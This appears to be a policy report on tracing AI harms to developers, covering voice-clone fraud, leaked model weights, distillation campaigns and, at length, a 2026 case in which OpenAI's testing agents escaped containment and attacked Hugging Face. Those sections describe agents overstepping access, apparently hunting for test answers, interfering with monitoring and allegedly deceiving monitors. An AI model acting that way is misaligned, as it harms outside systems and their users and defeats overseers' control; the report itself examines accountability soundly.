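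In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the voice company ElevenLabs and the other companies that had signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections, asking what they were doing to keep their promises. In August he published the replies and said he was disappointed that few companies gave people clear ways to report impersonation and have it dealt with. His letters were mainly about elections, but fraud victims need the same reporting channels, which a senator's letter cannot compel a company to provide.

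### Whether developers should check for consent

Voice companies can point to many lawful uses. Publishers produce audiobooks with synthetic voices, film studios dub actors into other languages, and people losing their speech to illness can keep a version of their own voice. The actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have licensed their voices to ElevenLabs. During the January 2023 episode, the company said people were "overwhelmingly" putting its technology to positive use. On this view, fraudsters are the right target, and the Manhattan case shows that police can find them.

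The claim about lawful use is probably true, though it comes from a company with an interest in making it. It is also of little use for estimating the amount of harm. If a service had five million customers and 99.99% of them were honest, the other 500 would be fraudsters, and each could call many families.

Critics reply that developers could easily stop much of this misuse. A service can show the customer a randomly chosen sentence, ask them to read it aloud and use software to compare the recording with the uploaded sample. The check would take less than a minute for someone cloning their own voice, and it would block anyone using a clip from a stranger's YouTube video. When Consumer Reports tested six companies in 2025, some already had a check of this kind, while others only asked customers to tick a box.

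The check is harder for some honest customers to pass. A studio may have an actor's signed contract but no access to the actor, and someone who has already lost their speech cannot read a new sentence. These customers would need a slower review by a person, which costs money. A determined fraudster might also use one company's clone to pass another company's check. These are reasons to allow exceptions, not to let everyone else clone a voice by ticking a box.

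Even a cheap consent check can lose a company money if it drives away a few subscribers and nobody ever traces a fraud to the company's tool. Better tracing would help more here than in the robocall case, where everyone soon knew the source. But a family that learned the developer's name would still face the gaps in the law that kept ElevenLabs out of court over the Biden call. And no company can impose a consent check on a fraudster who runs the cloning software on their own computer.

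## Leaked model weights

A developer loses control of a model when its weights leak, because anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer. The model's origin is usually obvious at once, since its name makes the files worth downloading. But nobody can recall the copies, and the person who leaked the weights may never be identified.

The developer is the victim of the leak, even if its model later harms other people. A company that sells access to a model loses money when others can run it for free, so it has a reason to guard the weights even if no outside victim could sue. But that reason comes only from the company's own losses and doesn't account for harm to other people.

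### Three leaks

**NovelAI, October 2022.** NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime. On October 6, 2022, days after its image generator launched, an intruder broke into its code repositories and stole the source code and image models. The files spread through BitTorrent, where downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. NovelAI confirmed the breach but never publicly identified the intruder.

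Eight weeks later, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), was still trying to have copies removed. It asked the code-hosting site GitHub to take down one user's repository and 22 copies of it, which linked to the leaked software and included some of the company's code. Anlatan had caught that user distributing its model and code once before. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. By then the company was selling newer models, so the old one had less commercial value.

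Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers on February 24, 2023, under a licence that banned commercial use. According to CyberScoop, it approved applicants case by case. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that about a week later, in March, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a BitTorrent link to the model. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. Futurism's *Loose Lips* reports that Meta did not deny the leak, and that the source was most likely someone with early access. Nobody has publicly identified "llamanon".

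Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) claimed exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository called "llama-dl". GitHub applied the notice to the network of 403 repositories copied from or connected to llama-dl, but copies of the files kept circulating on BitTorrent.

On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta a letter with nine questions, with answers due nine days later. The letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), said Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely. When someone asked for a note posing as a son who needed money, LLaMA wrote it and ChatGPT refused. The senators also asked whether Meta had changed its policies because of the leak. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment but reaffirmed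 a commitment to open science. On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted **miqu**, an unexplained language model, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its prompt format, the layout for its input text, resembled that of the French company Mistral, according to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*. Early tests also suggested that it was a strong commercial model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of them.

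Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, without naming either, and said the copy carried a watermark. Mistral could have used the watermark to trace the leak if each customer's copy had a different one, but Mensch didn't explain how the company identified the source.

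Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, but did not publicly demand that the site remove the files. When users debated removing the model, one of them wrote in *Ethical issue(s)* that Mistral "seems to not care". The company had less to lose than NovelAI. Mensch described miqu as an old model, and Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, which was already available to everyone.

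### Did the leak change Meta's policy?

There is a good case that the leak influenced Meta's decision to release its next model more widely. In March 2023, after the leak, Meta said it would keep sharing LLaMA only with selected researchers, according to *LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*. Four months later, it dropped that restriction for LLaMA's successor. In between, programmers had used LLaMA to build chatbots and had run it on laptops, which showed Meta what outsiders could do with its work. The leak had also weakened the argument for restricting similar models.

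Meta already favoured openness, so the leak may have changed only the timing of its releases. The company had released the weights of several earlier language models, including Galactica in November 2022, and the senators noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the leak, although that doesn't show how it planned to release the model.

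The second reading, that the leak sped up a move that suited Meta's business anyway, seems more likely. Internal plans from before March 2023 could settle the matter. gentic.news later relayed a report that Meta would reverse course and keep the weights of its newer Spark model closed, which also suggests that commercial strategy matters more than any leak.

On either reading, exposure did not make Meta guard its weights more closely. Meta did respond to one of the senators' complaints by training the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests and publishing rules against misuse. But it also released a base version without that training, and people can retrain the chat version to remove the refusals.

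### Which laws reach a leak

Copyright was the tool companies visibly used, and it worked without any court deciding whether it covers model weights. Under America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for its users' infringement by promptly removing material after a valid notice. The user can object, and the site can then restore the material unless the claimant sues. Developers can therefore quickly clear copies from large American sites, but the process does little about copies shared over BitTorrent or saved on someone's hard drive.

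A lawsuit would have raised the harder question of whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright protects original expression by a human author, but a computer sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors. A defendant could therefore argue that the weights have no author. The developer could reply that its staff made creative choices about the data and the training. None of the three companies tested these arguments in court. Anlatan's claim was safer than Meta's in one respect, because the repository also contained human-written source code, which copyright clearly covers.

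Trade-secret protection does not depend on authorship. It covers valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so NovelAI could have made a strong claim against its intruder. Meta's claim would have been weaker because the company had given LLaMA to many outside researchers. Such claims are most useful against the leaker and people who knowingly got the secret from them. Once thousands of strangers have the files, a court cannot make the information secret again.

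Contracts can be enforced against leakers who had permission to hold the weights. Mistral may have had a claim against its early-access customer, and Meta against a researcher who broke LLaMA's licence. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so neither company could enforce one against everyone who downloaded the files. Mistral announced no lawsuit against its customer, and suing over an employee's mistake could have put off other customers.

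Computer-crime law fits the NovelAI leak best, because someone broke in. It fits the other two poorly, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break the main federal hacking law by misusing information they are entitled to access. No charges over any of the three leaks have become public. For NovelAI and LLaMA, a prosecutor or plaintiff would have had to find the leaker before any of these legal questions arose.

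### Later harm from a leaked copy

In one documented case, a harm can be tied to a leaked model only because it occurred before the model's public release. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* says that the image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release, and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The incident is dated August 17, 2022, five days before the developer, Stability AI, released the weights to everyone. An identical image made a week later could have come from either the leaked or the public copy. The entry rests on a single news report and lists Stability AI among both those harmed and those responsible.

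There is little evidence of harm from the leaked LLaMA model. The senators cited people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and warned that spammers and criminals would use it too. They did not identify a fraud victim. One may well exist, but a scam message seldom shows which language model produced it, and the developer of a leaked model has no account logs to search.

Openly released models make it less important whether ordinary misuse came from leaked weights. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) counted 15 notable releases on Hugging Face between June 16 and July 14, 2026. The largest had 952 billion parameters (weights), compared with 65 billion for the largest LLaMA, and the 15 together had about 4.3 million downloads in 30 days. A spammer who could not get a leaked model would use one of these instead. So even if investigators traced a scam to leaked weights,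 the scam might have happened without the leak.

A leak adds more danger when the model can do something that no open model can. If thieves took the weights of a model with exceptional hacking skills, they could retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer could not cut off their access. Whether a developer should pay for harm that others cause with its model is a separate legal question.

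### Security promises

The best-known security failures at Anthropic in 2026 did not expose weights. In March, a packaging error revealed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. TechYes (2026) reports that they guessed the model's online location using information from a data breach at another company, Mercor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, using access given to a contractor.

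No one has publicly identified the group, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could end the outsiders' access because they were using the model online, whereas NovelAI had no way to cut off people who had its files.

Leading developers now promise to protect their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists weight security among their shared components. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4. One limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are enormous files, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft.

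*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not a determined foreign government. Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies meet even this level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the industry needs independent auditors who can examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can trust, as auditors do in other industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends independent audits for Google DeepMind and externally enforceable safety thresholds for OpenAI.

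Audits also need to be backed by enforcement. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards, and concluded that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. California began to build such a system in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and lets the state seek up to $1 million for a violation. As passed, though, the law makes a theft of weights reportable only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would have no duty under that rule to tell the state before someone was hurt.

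### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains another model on a strong model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an openly published example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen.

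AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors. On February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said it had traced them using internet addresses, request metadata and information from industry partners. In June, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses.

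On September 8, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, adding StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the four Anthropic had accused, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass on requests while hiding who sent them.

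The advisory says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of the models it lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. That error is a reason to want the underlying evidence, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

Anthropic also published new figures in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. The periods differ, so daily averages make the comparison fairer:

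| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If these figures are right, publicly naming the companies did not stop the copying, and there is no sign that embarrassment held either one back. In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Both totals were far higher in the summer, after the accusation had been reported worldwide. Some of the rise could reflect better detection, and the February figures may cover a different length of time.

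### What being named led to across the border

Chinese officials and commentators denied that the companies had done anything wrong. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

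The two governments had already discussed the issue privately. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if America tried to constrain its models.

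Unlike most victims of voice-clone fraud, Anthropic has its own logs and a contract that the accused companies allegedly broke. It could sue in America, but a judgment there would be hard to collect from a company whose staff and assets are in China, and a Chinese court might not treat distillation as a wrong.

The American government had other options but was slow to use them against the named firms. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List in response. The list restricts exports to the organisations on it. Members of Congress had proposed banning Chinese models from federal agencies and the military, but those bills had not become law. Such bans would take some customers from the developers but would not directly prevent distillation.

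Anthropic, the accuser, made the clearest change. By October, it had stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, added a system to detect bulk copying, banned tens of thousands of accounts and begun charging for some blocked requests. Anthropic says these measures cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of requests. The company acknowledged that it lost revenue and that some legitimate customers had to change their software. It accepted these drawbacks because it was protecting its own business, a motive that a voice-cloning company lacks when the victim is a stranger.

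Here, tracing helped without a court, because Anthropic knew what to block once it had identified the accounts in a copying campaign. There is some evidence that this worked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

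A new American rule may cause further delay. Since November 19, Chinese companies have faced licensing requirements aimed at stopping them from using large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips completely. The rule covers Chinese companies whether or not anyone has accused them of copying, so the accusations may have had little to do with it.

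Z.AI has kept releasing models, including the smaller GLM-5.4 on November 23. Developers can also look for American models with weaker protection, so Anthropic has urged its competitors to adopt similar defences. Martindale says that buying records of other people's conversations with the models is even harder to block, because it requires no suspicious account.

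## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. China's government, by contrast, had rejected the claim that its companies had copied Claude. OpenAI had built the models, run them and chosen the test, so it could not blame a customer. Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible and could afford lawyers. The case should therefore show whether identifying a developer can ever be enough to change what it does.

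OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use and was relying on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), citing California's later complaint, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board and roughly 700 went on to attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

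### From the first announcement to the lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an unusually automated attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI discloses earlier failures to contain its models |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| August 19 or later that month | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI |
| By August 24 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen its AI safety law |
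| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a report and lists new safeguards |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| September 30 | California subpoenas OpenAI |
| October | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 16 | California sues, and OpenAI announces four outside evaluators |

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI could therefore have tried to stay silent, although the police might eventually have traced the break-in to it. In *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, Saunders gives the company some credit for speaking up, but more for its July 20 disclosure of failures that nobody outside had caught.

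Hugging Face had good reasons for working with OpenAI instead of suing it. Its main loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. A lawsuit would have drawn attention to weaknesses in its own security, and its business depends on AI developers who publish their models on its site. It also needed OpenAI's records to understand what the agents had done. A court case would also have involved a difficult argument about intent, because American hacking law covers intentional access and OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack anyone.

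Hugging Face still spoke publicly about the break-in despite the partnership. It published its timeline and sent its AI policy manager, Ian Reynolds, to give the technical presentation at a policy discussion held by LawAI, a legal research organisation, and the think tank CSIS. But a victim that settles for cooperation has no reason to seek compensation from the developer for the risk to everyone else, so public officials had to address that risk.

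Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into an Australian government Medicare portal. The timing suggests that the attention on Hugging Face prompted some of these disclosures, although the companies may have found the cases only when they went back and looked.

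Alabama's attorney general quickly demanded evidence from OpenAI under a state law against deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. OpenAI had to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, describe its safety measures and produce documents showing any harm people had suffered. The subpoena also covers other break-ins by OpenAI's models and forbids the company to destroy relevant records, but it imposes no penalty for the attack itself.

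*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early November, a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general, and officials in California, Montana and Florida were also investigating the incident. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was looking into possible violations of consumer-protection law. These investigators already knew who had attacked Hugging Face, so they could focus on what OpenAI had known and what it had told the public.

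### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Officials learned of the break-in because the two companies announced it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published on the legal site Lawfare days after OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether state law would have forced OpenAI to report the break-in and answered "arguably no".

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the remaining category could apply. It has three conditions:

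1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena note that they may have just used every available means to finish the task, without trying to hide anything. The incident arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition looks hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and this incident fell far short of mass injury.

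Some of this analysis depends on facts that were not public in July. California has since alleged that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. If the state can prove this about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the condition about deception becomes easier to meet, but the condition about catastrophic risk does not.

A mandatory report would have contained little anyway. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which is less than OpenAI volunteered. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. Alabama's subpoena went much further on both points and relied on a consumer law that long predates AI agents.

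Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change may be sincere, but it also suits the company, because a stricter law would bind its competitors too, while a safeguard it adopted alone would put it at a disadvantage by slowing it down.

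European law was broader. The incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, though future ones may not be, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI notes that OpenAI did tell the European AI Office, which regulates these models. But in July Europe could not yet punish a company for failing to report. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, a post on the blog harmoniousdiscourse, the European rules started two weeks after the disclosures, and everything the public learned was a courtesy from the two companies.

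### What California alleges

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares.

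The unfair competition claim is largely about what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, the company gave assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it was breaking its own policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The attorney general can bring this claim without finding an injured person who is willing to sue, or showing that the developer is liable for someone else's crime. This avoids a problem that fraud victims and voters faced with voice-cloning companies.

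The nuisance claim requires a danger to the public, and an attack on one company doesn't clearly meet that requirement. California argues that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. It cites later discoveries that OpenAI's agents had attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Agents had also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

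Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Other sources offer some support for this. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent testing failures at leading AI companies.

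OpenAI can argue that foreseeing some kind of failure is different from foreseeing this one. Arnold and Llerena, who want stricter reporting laws, still found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and carry out a sophisticated plan. But the warnings reported by the Times would weaken that defence if they described the weakness the agents later exploited.

Two weeks before the suit, Nguyen and colleagues had warned that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of the managers' decisions could end up building the company's defence for it. In his complaint, Bonta likewise focuses on the company's decisions and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He attributes the attack to OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models without proper oversight. This shifts the case from which model carried out the attack, a question OpenAI has already answered, to whose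 failure made it possible.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. By the state's figures, OpenAI therefore kept more than 53 incidents from the public, though *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) treats all of them as hidden. Some may have been trivial, since a model that briefly reached a website it should not have might count the same as one that attacked a company. The gap between the two counts is more useful to California as evidence that OpenAI's public account of its safety was misleading than as a measure of harm.

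If California's complaint is right, OpenAI did not cooperate fully after its admission in July. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes this and says it has engaged constructively. A company can openly accept that a harm was traced to it and still withhold the details that would show how much it was at fault.

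### How large the penalty could be

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders to stop the practices.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what a court counts as one violation. The table below assumes that both defendants pay the full $2,500 for each violation, and compares the total with annual revenue of $20 billion, a round figure used for illustration. OpenAI may well earn more.

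| What the court counts | Violations | Penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 | Almost nothing |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 0.002% |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 0.02% |
| 40,000 people who received misleading statements | 40,000 | $200 million | 1% |
| A million people who received misleading statements | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 25% |

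If the court counts incidents, the penalty is trivial. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $400,000 about every ten and a half minutes. It would take about 40,000 violations to cost OpenAI 1% of a year's revenue, and nobody alleges nearly that many attacks.

The state could reach 40,000 violations by counting people who received misleading statements, because that is only about one Californian in a thousand. A California appeals court accepted a similar count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. But Johnson & Johnson had aimed its marketing at doctors and patients choosing a medical device. California would have to show who was likely to see OpenAI's statements about testing, and few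 ChatGPT users read a company's safety documents.

It is also hard to predict how much profit OpenAI would have to surrender. OpenAI does not sell its tests, so the state would need to show what the company gained by running them without enough protection. The state could argue that OpenAI got its models to market sooner, but the value of that time would be hard to estimate, and a company that spends more than it earns can argue that it had no profit to surrender.

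A court order could matter more than any likely penalty because the executives, according to the employees' account in the Times, worried about release dates. If a judge required OpenAI to prove that a test environment was secure before each test, even a short delay could be expensive. Revenue of $20 billion a year is about $385 million a week. A delay that cost a tenth of a week's revenue would be nearly a hundred times the penalty for 80 incidents. OpenAI also could not treat violating an order as a routine expense, because a judge can punish repeated disobedience with contempt.

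An effective court order is hard to write. "Test your models safely" is too vague to enforce, while a list of specific controls could be out of date within months. The court would also need someone with technical expertise to check compliance.

### OpenAI's claim that California singled it out

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He listed steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

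The disclosures by Anthropic and Google support part of this. Their models also broke into real systems during tests, and both companies are based in California, where Bonta could sue them too. OpenAI's admitted total is much larger than Anthropic's four and Google's three, but the numbers are not comparable, because a company that looks harder for failures, or defines them more broadly, will report more. If a state sues whichever company has admitted the most, others will learn to look less carefully or say less.

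But a common problem is not necessarily an excuse, as the 1932 ruling against the tugboat operators without a radio showed. The defence also does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on OpenAI's own statements. Officials have also looked at other AI companies. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic as well, and the California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring other companies' compliance with state law.

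### What OpenAI changed, and when

The clearest actions OpenAI took before any known subpoena were its disclosures of July 20 and 21 and its partnership with Hugging Face. These gave outsiders information but did not by themselves make the next test safer. OpenAI may also have begun securing its test environments then, as any company would after such a failure.

In its August 26 report, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. These measures go well beyond a narrow patch because they should protect any potential victim, not just Hugging Face. Alabama's subpoena dates from August 19 or later that month, so it may have arrived before or after the report. Either way, OpenAI must have expected legal trouble by then, since its agents had broken into another company and the police already knew about the attack.

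By the time California sued, OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, Mills reports. The company is unlikely to have arranged this in a day, so the suit itself probably wasn't the cause. But the investigation behind the suit had been public for two months and may have made outside evaluators more attractive to OpenAI.

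Outsiders can confirm only some of these changes. The technical and independent reports that Pusateri cited are public, and the evaluators can eventually describe what access they received. But the public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements about its isolated environments and monitoring, and California argues that the company's statements on this same subject were unreliable. In early October OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had been able to interfere with its monitoring, which shows that the company was looking for problems but had not yet solved this one. At the LawAI event, Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate.

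In the months before the attack, employees warned executives privately and, by their account, nothing changed. After the attack became public, OpenAI announced safeguards within weeks. Publicity probably contributed, but so did the threat of legal action, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act. Its agents had compromised its own systems, and businesses that give those agents access to their computers could see an attack on another company as a warning about the product they were paying for. ElevenLabs' customers had no such reason to worry after the fake Biden call. The case is therefore weak evidence that exposure alone changes a developer's behaviour.

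A week after filing the suit, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News coverage up to early December mentioned no ruling. If the court rejects OpenAI's first attempts to have the suit dismissed, California can ask it to make the company hand over internal records. Those should show what happened in the undisclosed incidents, and whether OpenAI had planned any of its new safeguards before Hugging Face noticed the attack.

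## Cases where a traced harm did change a product or a company

After the break-in at Hugging Face, publicity, legal threats and OpenAI's own interests pushed the company in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Four other episodes are easier to compare, because different people had the power to act in each. A California agency took a robotaxi company's driverless cars off the road in a day. Parents sued two chatbot companies after their children died. Governments on several continents pursued the companies behind the Grok chatbot over sexualised pictures of real people. Microsoft fixed an image generator within days, although no authority had acted against it.

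### Cruise and the suspended permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

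The harm took no effort to trace, because the car belonged to Cruise and its cameras had recorded the collision. The dispute was over what Cruise had told officials. On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, citing both safety and the company's failure to disclose full details, according to KQED. The DMV said the video Cruise showed it ended before the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. A law firm investigating for Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

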